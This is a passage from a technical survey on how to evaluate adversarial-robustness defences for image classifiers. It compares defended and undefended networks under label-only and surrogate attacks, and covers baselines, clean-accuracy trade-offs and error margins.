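Mahmood and colleagues built nearly all their CIFAR-10 defences on the same type of network as the baseline. One exception combined four smaller networks, trained for 400 passes through the data instead of the baseline's 200. Another, k-Winner-Take-All, which replaces part of the calculation inside each layer, used a different software library. Its clean accuracy was 5.3 points below the baseline's, which they attribute to the software and not necessarily to the defence. They left adversarial training out of all their models because it can be added to almost any defence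 and would have made it harder to tell where a gain came from.

Training choices can matter just as much. Barrage of Random Transforms is a defence that alters each image in several random ways before classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues trained it in two ways. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.65% when they started from an already trained network and 70.53% when they started from scratch. If they had tried only the first method, they would have attributed to the defence a loss of almost 8 points that better training could recover.

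Running the same attack code on the defended and undefended models can produce an unequal test. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks and their default settings come from work on existing models and may fail on a new defence. It is fairer to give both attackers the same access, perturbation limit and query budget, and to put the same effort into tuning each attack. If a tester tunes the attack only for the defended model, V may be too high and the gain too small.

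A tester also has to decide what counts as undefended. Mahmood and colleagues use a plain network. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking the defended model and removing only the parts meant to provide security. If the resulting model still seems robust, the changes left in it are probably interfering with the attack. Suppose that under attack the full model keeps 40% accuracy, the model without its security parts 30%, and a plain network 5%. The full model gains 35 points over the plain network, but the security parts account for only 10 of them.

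Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for defences that have adjustable strength or use randomness. Turning the strength down should make the model vulnerable. If the defence makes random choices, the tester can hold them constant, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness to see whether the success rate falls.

### Gains paid for with clean accuracy

To judge a defence, readers need both the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack of the defended and undefended models. The two hypothetical defences below show why the gain in accuracy under attack is not enough on its own.

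| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gain | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 5% | – | – |
| Defence 1 | 94% | 45% | 40 points | 1 point |
| Defence 2 | 80% | 50% | 45 points | 15 points |

Defence 2 has the larger gain, but it makes many more mistakes on ordinary images. Which one is better depends on how many images an attacker has altered. If all mistakes are equally costly, a defence is worth having when the share of attacked images exceeds

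clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + gain)

This threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%, for Defence 1 and 15/60, or 25%, for Defence 2. Defence 2 is better than Defence 1 only if attackers alter more than about 74% of images. Mistakes chosen by an attacker may do much more harm than accidental ones, which would lower these thresholds. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack are not very harmful, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

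Success rates can completely hide a loss of clean accuracy. A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has a clean accuracy of 10%. No attack can change its answers, so every attack has a success rate of zero, and its accuracy under attack is also 10%. If V is 0%, this useless program gains 10 points.

A defence that lowers clean accuracy can also have a negative gain when the attack does almost nothing. In one surrogate-based test, the undefended network scored 92.3% under attack, close to its clean accuracy of 92.78%. The version of Barrage of Random Transforms with ten types of transformation scored 45.7 points lower. Its clean accuracy was 44.1 points lower, so nearly all of that difference came from mistakes it would have made without an attack.

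Comparisons between mismatched models can also hide the loss of clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the top CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's, but the top model is also larger. Bunzel found bigger average losses between models with identical architectures.

### The error of a difference

A gain has a larger margin of error than either of the accuracies it comes from. If a tester measures D and V on separate random samples of n images, the margin at 95% confidence is about

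1.96 × √(D(1 − D)/n + V(1 − V)/n)

With both accuracies near 50% and 1,000 images in each of two independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a single accuracy. With 100 images in each sample, it is almost 14 points, so a measured gain of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Using the same images for both models usually reduces the error, because images that are easy or hard for both no longer affect the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only the defended model survives the attack on 130 and only the undefended model on 30. The gain is 10 points, and the margin is

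1.96 × √((0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10²)/1,000)

or about 2.4 points. To calculate this, readers need the results for each image or at least these two counts. The benefit is small when V is near zero, because the undefended model then fails on almost every image. With D at 60% and V at 5%, the margin is 3.3 points for separate samples and at best 3.1 for shared ones.

These margins don't include differences between training runs. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can have somewhat different accuracies under attack. A tester should train several copies of each model to show that a method helps, and not just that one model did better than another.

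### Two more comparison models

Almost any working attack defeats an undefended network, so a low V doesn't show how well the attack performs on a model that is harder to fool. In Chen and Gu's tests, HopSkipJump and RayS were almost equally successful on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but their results on the adversarially trained one differed by 22.8 points. Testers can see how far a weaker attack falls short by including an adversarially trained model whose accuracy under the strongest available attack is known.

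The adversarially trained model is also a standard for judging new defences. If it gains 50 points, a new defence that gains 20 with the same loss of clean accuracy offers little. Carlini and colleagues insist that such comparisons use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the older defence. If its designers reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the new defence should be compared with 80%.

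The other useful comparison is a trivial defence that has the same drawbacks as the new one. If a new method slightly distorts each image and loses 10 points of clean accuracy, the tester can blur the images until an ordinary network also loses 10 points. If the new method then gains 20 points of accuracy under attack and the blur gains 18, the new method is only 2 points better than blurring. For a defence that combines three networks, the natural comparison is three ordinary networks that vote.

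Mahmood and colleagues raise a similar question about ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds each image before classifying it. The compression network adds layers, and earlier work had found that deeper networks can be harder to fool with images made on a surrogate model. They ask whether a much deeper ordinary network would do as well, but leave the experiment to others.

### Guidelines since 2019

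Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist in 2019 and intended to keep updating it. They warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. Later work has paid more attention to the quality of the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that tests of new attacks are often inconsistent. It presents AttackBench, which tests attack programs under a common procedure and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Researchers can use the ranking to choose a program likely to expose a model's weaknesses.

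*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks later broke. It credits public leaderboards with making results comparable, but notes that they barred defences that were hard to evaluate, including those with randomness or steps without a usable gradient. This exclusion matters for label-only attacks, and anyone who wants to judge an excluded defence has to compare it with an undefended model separately.

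Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. They nevertheless recommend working on such narrowly defined problems, because researchers can measure progress on them and compare methods properly. Baselines are also affordable for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. A single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, which rules out many comparisons that require training a second model from scratch.

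## Gradient-hiding and specially trained defences under decision-based attacks

Defensive distillation, a 2016 defence, hides a network's gradient almost completely. Brendel and colleagues tested it alongside undefended networks of the same architecture, so it is a good first case for the baseline comparison.

### How distillation hides the gradient

A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into scores that add up to 1. Distillation adds a temperature T to this conversion:

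score of class i = e^(x_i/T) / Σ_j e^(x_j/T)

where x_i is the logit of class i. A higher temperature makes the scores more even. With logits of 4 and 0, the first class scores 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.60 at T = 10.

The training has three steps:

1. The developers train a first network, the teacher, in the usual way but at temperature T.
2. They train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's scores, again at temperature T.
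3. They use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Suppose T is 100. To score 0.98 for a class during training, the second network needs logits of about 400 and 0, because the formula divides them by 100. When the temperature drops to 1, the other class's score becomes e^(−400), or about 10^(−174), which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit precision. The gradient of the usual training error is proportional to the difference between the scores and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. That difference is now zero, so an attacker who relies on the gradient has no direction to follow.

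Brendel and colleagues report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It returned to almost 100% once attackers used the gradients of the logits instead.

Changing the temperature can't affect the label, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves the largest one largest. It hides the gradient without moving the decision boundary. If a distilled network is harder to fool, the reason must be its training on the teacher's scores.

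### Distilled networks under label-only attacks

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on a standard and a distilled network for each of two datasets. The scores below are the median squared ℓ2 size of the adversarial perturbations, divided by the number of pixel values, in millionths. The last two columns convert the scores to plain ℓ2 sizes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Score, standard | Score, distilled | ℓ2 size, standard | ℓ2 size, distilled |
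|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,600 | 4,200 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The fast gradient sign method failed on the distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were 1.08 times as long on the distilled network as on the standard one for MNIST, and 1.52 times as long for CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar" and conclude that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the size increases by about half, which is hard to call similar. They report only one network of each kind, so the increase could be a real effect of training on the teacher's scores or a chance difference between two training runs. It makes little practical difference because both CIFAR-10 medians are well below the usual limit of 0.5, so an attacker with enough queries fools either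 network on more than half of the images.

HopSkipJump gave a similar result with far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues attacked a distilled MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which is large but leaves the digits readable. The attack succeeded on 86% of the images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Chen and colleagues did not include an undefended network in this test. On the undefended MNIST network in their main experiments, the median perturbation was 0.235 after 1,000 queries, so more than half of the images were also within the limit.

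### Adversarial training moves the boundary

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and returns "cat" below 0.25 and "dog" above. The original input is 0.20, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.10. Hiding the gradient doesn't stop an attacker from submitting 0.26 and getting "dog".

Adversarial training moves the boundary itself. In each round, the developers search within the limit for the change that most increases the network's error, which here gives an input of 0.30, and then adjust the network to return "cat" for that input. Once the boundary lies beyond 0.30, no attacker can succeed within the limit, however much of the network they can see. With real images, the search covers thousands of dimensions and misses some adversarial examples, so the protection is incomplete.

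Chen and colleagues attacked a public MNIST network trained this way, under the same limit of 0.3. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of the images, leaving the network 87.58% accurate. The table also includes the undefended MNIST network that Chen and Gu attacked under the same limit.

| MNIST network | HopSkipJump's query budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Chen and Gu) | 10,000 | 91.2% |
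| Distilled (Chen and colleagues) | 50,000 | 99% |
| Adversarially trained (Chen and colleagues) | 50,000 | 11.0% |

These are three different networks, so subtracting one rate from another wouldn't give a proper accuracy gain. But differences in architecture are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 99% versus 11%.

The basic iterative method, a gradient-based attack much like PGD, succeeded on only 7.4% of the images for the adversarially trained network. A label-only attack that beats a gradient-based one is normally a sign of gradient masking. Here the gradient-based attack was probably weak, because Chen and colleagues note that 87.58% is close to the best results of white-box attacks on the same network. They also found that the Boundary Attack didn't work for the ℓ∞ measure, so a tester who relied on it would have overrated any defence designed for that measure.

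*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) provides a better-matched comparison on CIFAR-10, using the same ResNet-32 classifier trained with and without adversarial training. The Boundary Attack's average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.11 for the undefended network and 0.88 for the adversarially trained one, an eightfold increase, compared with a factor of about 1.5 for distillation. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%.

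### Models that seemed to beat adversarial training

A network in adversarial training only has to withstand the examples that the training search finds. It can do this by moving the decision boundary farther from the training images or by making the search fail. Brendel and colleagues mention that many robust training methods produce a flat plateau with a sharp edge around each training image, which misleads attacks that use gradients or estimate them from scores.

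Chen and Gu used RayS to check five published models for this problem. One had ordinary adversarial training. Another used TRADES, a well-established variant that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The other three were newer and had reported better results:

- Sensible adversarial training stops the search for each image as soon as it finds an adversarial example.
- Feature scattering generates its training examples without using the labels.
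- Adversarial interpolation generates altered labels along with the altered images.

All five models were WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The tests used 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and 40,000 queries for the label-only attacks. The margin attack in the table is PGD with a different measure of error, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps | HopSkipJump | RayS |
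|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.5% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial | 91.9% | 62.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 72.8% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

The three newer models beat ordinary adversarial training by 11 to 24.5 points under PGD but trail it by 7 to 11.5 points under RayS. TRADES and ordinary adversarial training each score about the same under both attacks, as expected if their gradients are informative and RayS is a strong attack.

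The average distance that RayS found to the decision boundary supports the same conclusion. It was 0.038 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but only 0.029 to 0.031 for the other three. PGD had failed to reach the boundaries of these three, even though they were closer to the images.

The tables for these models include no undefended WideResNet. One would probably have scored close to zero under both attacks, since RayS reduced Chen and Gu's smaller undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.2% accuracy. All three newer models would then have shown accuracy gains of more than 40 points, and those gains would have been largely real. But their designers claimed to have improved on adversarial training, and testing that claim requires a comparison with an ordinary adversarially trained network rather than an undefended one.

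The gap is smaller when each defence is judged by its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. For ordinary adversarial training, that is 50.6%, under 100 steps of PGD, which is 3.7 points above adversarial interpolation's 46.9%. With 1,000 images, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The results rule out the large improvements that PGD seemed to show, but they don't prove that adversarial interpolation is worse than ordinary adversarial training.

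The newer models also make fewer mistakes on unaltered images. Sensible adversarial training is 4.5 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on these images and 11.5 points less accurate under RayS. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the better choice when attackers alter fewer than about 28% of the images.

### Why PGD missed the closer boundary

Chen and Gu attribute part of the failure to the measure of error that PGD tries to increase. The standard measure, cross-entropy, depends only on the score of the correct class. Suppose two altered images of a cat both score 0.40 for "cat". The first also scores 0.39 for "dog", while the second spreads the remaining 0.60 evenly over nine classes. Cross-entropy is the same for both, even though only the first is almost across the decision boundary.

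The results for feature scattering support this explanation. With 100 steps, PGD left the model with 70.4% accuracy, and the margin attack reduced this to 54.8%. The two score-based attacks differed in the same way. SignHunter, which uses cross-entropy, left 67.3%, and Square Attack, which uses the margin, left 55.3%.

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because RayS still went 10 to 22 points below the margin attack on the three newer models. RayS compares directions by their distance to the boundary, and closer is always better, so it has no measure of error that could mislead it. Liu and colleagues' analysis of why changing signs works relates RayS's choices to the gradient at the boundary point it has reached. PGD starts at or near the original image, so a plateau there would hinder PGD much more than RayS.

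A label-only attack can reveal masking only if it is strong enough to get near the decision boundary, and some would not have exposed these models. HopSkipJump left accuracy clearly lower than PGD did only on adversarial interpolation, and on sensible adversarial training it left accuracy higher. Sign-OPT left all five models with accuracies between 84.0% and 88.2%, which would have hidden the problem completely.

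### A defence with a sparse code

Bakiskan and colleagues designed a defence that needs no adversarial examples in training. It processes each CIFAR-10 image before the ResNet-32 classifies it:

1. It cuts the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. It compares each patch with 500 stored patterns, learned from unaltered images. Each comparison gives a coefficient that measures how strongly the pattern is present.
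3. For each patch, it keeps the 15 largest coefficients and discards the rest. It also discards any that are below a threshold, and replaces each remaining coefficient with a fixed positive or negative value.
4. A small network turns these values back into an array the size of the image, which the ResNet-32 then classifies.

The threshold is three times the largest change that a perturbation within the chosen ℓ∞ limit can make to the coefficient. If that largest change is 1, the threshold is 3. A coefficient of 5 can then move only between 4 and 6, so the attacker can't push it below the threshold. A coefficient of 3.4 can drop to 2.4, which is below the threshold, and disappear. The attacker can therefore add or remove some patterns but can't reverse a pattern's sign.

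The third step has no usable gradient, so Bakiskan and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients for their white-box attacks. The table compares the defence with an undefended ResNet-32 and two adversarially trained ones. The last two columns give the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that the label-only attacks found.

| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box, ℓ∞ 8/255 | White-box, ℓ2 0.6 | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
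|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.3% | 52.1% | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| Sparse code | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 3.04 | 3.43 |

Under HopSkipJump, the boundary appears to be 11 times as far away with the sparse code as in the undefended network, and 1.6 times as far as with adversarial training. But the paper gives no query budget or success rate for HopSkipJump, so these distances can't be converted to accuracy under attack. The budget was probably small, because HopSkipJump's average distance on the undefended network is nearly three times the Boundary Attack's, although HopSkipJump usually finds smaller perturbations with the same number of queries.

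The white-box results also suggest that the label-only distances for the sparse code are much too large. The ℓ∞ attack reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 37.3%, fooling the model on 56% of the images it had labelled correctly. A change of at most 8/255 in each value has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so each of these images has an adversarial example within that distance. For the true average distance to be 3.43, the other 44% would need to average at least 5.6, a typical change of about 26/255 in every pixel value. HopSkipJump more likely missed many closer examples.

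The way the code works may explain this. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from tiny random changes to the image. Near this model's boundary, the label may depend on whether one coefficient is just above or below its threshold. The estimate would then show how to cross that threshold but not how to reach a smaller perturbation overall.

Bakiskan and colleagues found a clearer failure with ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. On 100 images per model, ZOO succeeded on every image against the other three models but on only 7% against the sparse code, which hardly reacts to changes in single values. They acknowledge that this result doesn't show the defence to be secure. The successful attacks on the sparse code had an average perturbation of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the undefended network, so the average alone would make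 the sparse code look like the weakest of the four models.

Under the white-box ℓ∞ attack, the sparse code improves accuracy over the undefended network by 37.3 points, compared with 43.3 for adversarial training, but it reduces clean accuracy less. That gain may still be an overestimate. When Bakiskan and colleagues increased the number of random starting points for their attack from 10 to 100, the defended model's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 38.4%, and more starting points might lower it further. The evidence for the defence is stronger for other kinds of perturbation. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the total size of the changes, it kept 47.1% accuracy, compared with 20.0% for the adversarially trained networks, which were trained to resist only ℓ∞ perturbations.

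### Standard and adversarially trained networks side by side

BlackboxBench tests attacks that query the target on both standard and adversarially trained networks, but the architectures match only on ImageNet, where Zheng and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the adversarially trained models are WideResNets and the standard ones are not, so differences in the results may partly reflect the architecture.

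The ImageNet comparison used targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and 100,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues describe the results for the defended models only roughly:

- OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.
- QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on around 40% of the images.
- RayS and the Sign Flip Attack, which also searches by changing signs, succeeded on more than 70%.
- MCG, a score-based attack that also uses surrogates, lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate on the standard ResNet-50.

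These figures make adversarial training look much weaker than Chen and Gu's do, but they need careful interpretation because targeted success rates can't be converted to accuracy under attack. One of the adversarially trained networks had also trained with a limit of only 1/255, about an eighth of the limit in the test. Its clean accuracy was just 43.5%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

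The rate for RayS is also surprising. Xu and colleagues describe RayS as limited to untargeted attacks, and in the tests of GuidedRay, a targeted version succeeded on no ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, even with a limit of 0.2. A budget 20 times as large may explain some of the difference, but the 70% isn't a reliable estimate of how often a label-only attacker would succeed.

Zheng and colleagues also observe that attacks need about as many queries on adversarially trained networks as on the standard one but succeed less often. Their query counts leave out failed attacks, so the similar counts apply only to the images that remained vulnerable. Adversarial training may have greatly increased the number of queries needed for the other images, or made successful attacks on them impossible within the query limit.

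Recent attack papers use adversarially trained networks mainly to compare attacks. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack did better than earlier label-only attacks on both standard and adversarially trained models, especially with few queries. In the ImageNet tests of DACES, most of the attack's lead over HopSkipJump came from the adversarially trained networks. Tests on undefended networks alone can miss such differences, and a defence may look stronger than it is when tested with an attack chosen from those results.

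### Images made on surrogate models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 attacks on leading defended ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Most of the attacks rely on surrogate models. One of the strongest, LGV, generates its images on a collection of slightly different surrogate networks. Its success rate was 87.39% on a standard model and 2.17% on an adversarially trained model from 2020.

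That drop is weak evidence of how well the model resists label-only attackers who query it directly. Images made on a surrogate fool the target only if the two models share weaknesses, and adversarial training changes those weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues found the same effect with another surrogate-based attack. When they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, an adversarially trained network of a different architecture was a better surrogate than the standard ResNet-50. A decision-based attacker doesn't depend on this similarity, because every label comes from the target itself.

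Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks can indicate robustness to black-box ones. They base this on models optimised against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used in RobustBench's standard test. The conclusion doesn't extend to accuracy under PGD alone, since the three newer models that Chen and Gu tested ranked above TRADES under PGD but below it under RayS.

Some of the protection against surrogate-based attacks also disappears when the attacker chooses a better surrogate. Adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across the attacks and target models. The success rate of BASES, which reweights its surrogates according to the target's responses, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models.

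## Nine published defences compared with undefended networks

Mahmood and colleagues made the fullest use of the undefended baseline in *Beware the Black-Box*, where they ran the same attacks on nine published defences and on undefended networks. Their attacker trains a surrogate on labels obtained from the target and never searches for the decision boundary. They left out attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS because earlier work had reported that these do badly against models with random behaviour. Only four of the nine defences use randomness, so this is a weak reason for not running the attacks on the other five. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun list the group's surrogate method among transfer attacks, separately from decision-based ones.

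### Training a surrogate from labels

The attacker starts with some or all of the images used to train the target but discards their labels. The attack then has five steps:

1. The attacker submits each image to the target and records the label.
2. The attacker trains a small network, the surrogate, to predict these labels.
3. For each image, the attacker makes a copy in which every pixel value moves up or down by a tenth of the full range, whichever raises the surrogate's score for the recorded label. This doubles the number of images.
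4. The attacker gets labels for the new images and trains the surrogate again, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has trained four times.
5. The attacker runs a gradient-based attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting images to the target.

An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has a collection of 400,000 by the last round of training, and each image needs a label from the target. Starting with 1% of the training images reduces this to 4,000. The attacker needs these labels only once and can then attack any number of images at one query each. RayS, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image, could use 400,000 queries on 40 images.

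Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the surrogate on the original labels and never queries the target during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, they found that using labels from the target instead raised the success rate by 20 percentage points or more against seven of the nine defences.

### The nine defences and the test

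| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) | Alters each image in several random ways, such as swirling, zooming and JPEG compression |
| ComDefend | Compresses the image with one network, adds noise and rebuilds it with another |
| The Odds Are Odd (Odds) | Adds noise to many copies of the image and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously |
| Feature Distillation | Applies a form of JPEG compression that keeps the frequencies the classifier relies on most |
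| Buffer Zones | Gives differently altered copies to several networks and rejects the image unless all agree |
| Ensemble Diversity (ADP) | Averages three networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes |
| Distribution Classifier | Resizes and pads the image at random many times, then classifies the spread of scores |
| Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) | Has four networks predict the bits of a code word that stands for the class |
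| k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA) | Keeps only the largest outputs within each layer, which disrupts the gradient |

Most of these defences appeared at leading conferences, and their designers had tested them mainly with gradient-based attacks. Researchers with full access to the models had already found weaknesses in Odds, ADP, ECOC and k-WTA. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know whether these defences would withstand an attacker with less access.

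The undefended networks were a ResNet56 for CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 92.78%, and a VGG16 for Fashion-MNIST, with 93.56%. Mahmood and colleagues attacked each surrogate with six methods: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, the momentum iterative method (MIM), PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a variant of it that also penalises the total change. MIM takes small steps along the gradient and carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Each method had a targeted and an untargeted version. The ℓ∞ limits were 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, or about 13 and 25 on the 255-step pixel scale, and each test used 1,000 images.

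### Most of the gains are small

Untargeted MIM was the most effective attack on the undefended networks, so it left the most room for improvement. When the attacker had all the training data, the undefended CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on 259 of 1,000 images. Buffer Zones with eight networks withstood it on 926, and k-WTA on 135. Subtracting the undefended score gives the gains:

Buffer Zones: 92.6 − 25.9 = 66.7 points

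k-WTA: 13.5 − 25.9 = −12.4 points

The attack therefore succeeded more often against k-WTA than against an undefended network. The table gives the gains under this attack and the changes in clean accuracy, all in percentage points.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 gain | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST gain | Fashion-MNIST clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones, 8 networks | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
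| Buffer Zones, 2 networks | +49.3 | −7.7 | +62.0 | −8.2 |
| Odds | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| BaRT, 4 transformations | +18.4 | −17.7 | +27.3 | −10.6 |
| Feature Distillation | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| ComDefend | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution Classifier | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ECOC | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| ADP | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-WTA | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

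On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points. The exceptions were Buffer Zones and Odds on CIFAR-10, and Buffer Zones and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST, and all of them lost clean accuracy. Four defences on each dataset scored below the undefended network, but with 1,000 images per test, differences of up to about 4 points on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. The losses for ADP and k-WTA on CIFAR-10 are too large to be explained by chance.

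The threshold of 25 points is reasonable for CIFAR-10 under this attack, because a gain of that size would raise the score to 50.9%, and the attack would fail about half the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the undefended network scored only 11.1%, so the attack could still succeed on nearly two thirds of the images after a defence gained 25 points. BaRT with eight transformations gained 25.4 points there and passed the threshold, while BaRT with one transformation gained 22.8 and failed. The threshold favours the version with eight transformations even though the two gains are nearly the same and that version lost 22.1 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.2 for the version with one.

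### Gains grow with the attacker's training data

The attacker's share of the training data strongly affects the gain. The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10 under untargeted MIM, with the gains in brackets.

| Training data | Undefended | Buffer Zones, 8 networks | Odds | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% (+20.0) | 89.7% (+10.4) | 77.5% (−1.8) |
| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% (+37.4) | 75.8% (+16.1) | 33.9% (−25.8) |
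| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% (+52.1) | 61.1% (+18.5) | 18.5% (−24.1) |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% (+55.0) | 58.8% (+19.6) | 14.9% (−24.3) |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% (+66.7) | 57.8% (+31.9) | 13.5% (−12.4) |

The gain for Buffer Zones more than triples as the attacker gets more data, even though the defence's own score falls. When the attacker has 1% of the data, the largest possible gain is 20.7 points, so Buffer Zones would fail a 25-point threshold even though it stops almost every attack.

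Odds passes the threshold only in the last row. When the share of data rises from 75% to 100%, its score falls by 1 point and the undefended network's falls by 13.3, so the gain jumps because the baseline gets worse. A surrogate's quality can vary from one training run to the next, and these figures don't show how much. To be sure that Odds belongs among the exceptions, a tester would need to train several surrogates for each model.

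On Fashion-MNIST, extra data stops helping the attacker much sooner. The undefended network scored 47.5% when the attacker had 1% of the data, and between 10.7% and 13.5% with any of the larger shares.

### Causes other than the defence

Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge several differences between the models that could affect the comparison. One is BaRT's low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 48% with ten transformations, which accounts for most of its losses when the attack is weak. They also had to rebuild BaRT from its designers' advice because no code was available, and the designers had tested it only on ImageNet's much larger images.

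The study attributes k-WTA's lower CIFAR-10 scores to its lower clean accuracy, which came from using different software. This is not convincing, because the scores cover only images that each model labelled correctly before the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, k-WTA lost only 0.5 points of clean accuracy and still scored 4.8 points below the baseline. The study does not explain the result for ADP, whose clean accuracy was higher than the undefended network's. The surrogate may imitate these two models better, but the study did not measure that.

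ComDefend's gains of 7 to 8 points could come from the extra layers of its compression networks. Feature Distillation was designed for ImageNet, and Mahmood and colleagues tried 100 combinations of compression settings to adapt it to smaller images. None gave both high clean accuracy and good resistance on Fashion-MNIST.

The results for Odds are the hardest to trust. Its settings control what share of unaltered images it wrongly flags, so clean accuracy should fall as that share rises. In the published CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy instead rises from 0.3% when the share is 1% to 99.3% when it is 80%. Either the table is mislabelled or the implementation is faulty.

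### A metric that includes clean accuracy

The scores exclude images that a model got wrong or rejected before the attack, so the published gains leave out most of the loss in clean accuracy.

The designers of Buffer Zones had already proposed a metric that includes this cost. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, define δ as the drop from the undefended network's clean accuracy to the defended model's accuracy under attack:

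δ = p − p_d × (1 − α)

where p is the undefended network's clean accuracy, p_d is the defended model's clean accuracy and α is the attack's success rate. A smaller δ is better. For CIFAR-10 and untargeted MIM, the calculation is

Buffer Zones: 0.9278 − 0.7565 × 0.926 = 0.2273

Undefended: 0.9278 − 0.9278 × 0.259 = 0.6875

The accuracy gain over all test images is the difference between the two values, 46.0 points. The published gain is 66.7 points, 20.7 points higher.

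The same correction reduces the gain for Odds on CIFAR-10 from 31.9 to 17.2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduces the gain for BaRT's best version, which uses six transformations, from 30.6 to about 22 points. The 22-point figure is approximate because BaRT behaves randomly and may misclassify an image once and classify it correctly the next time. After the correction, Buffer Zones is the only one of the nine defences that gains more than 25 points on either dataset under this attack.

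The metric δ assumes that an attacker has altered every image. If all mistakes are equally serious, the corrected gains imply that Buffer Zones with eight networks is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 when attackers alter more than about 27% of the images. The threshold for Odds is 55%.

### Rejected images count as successes

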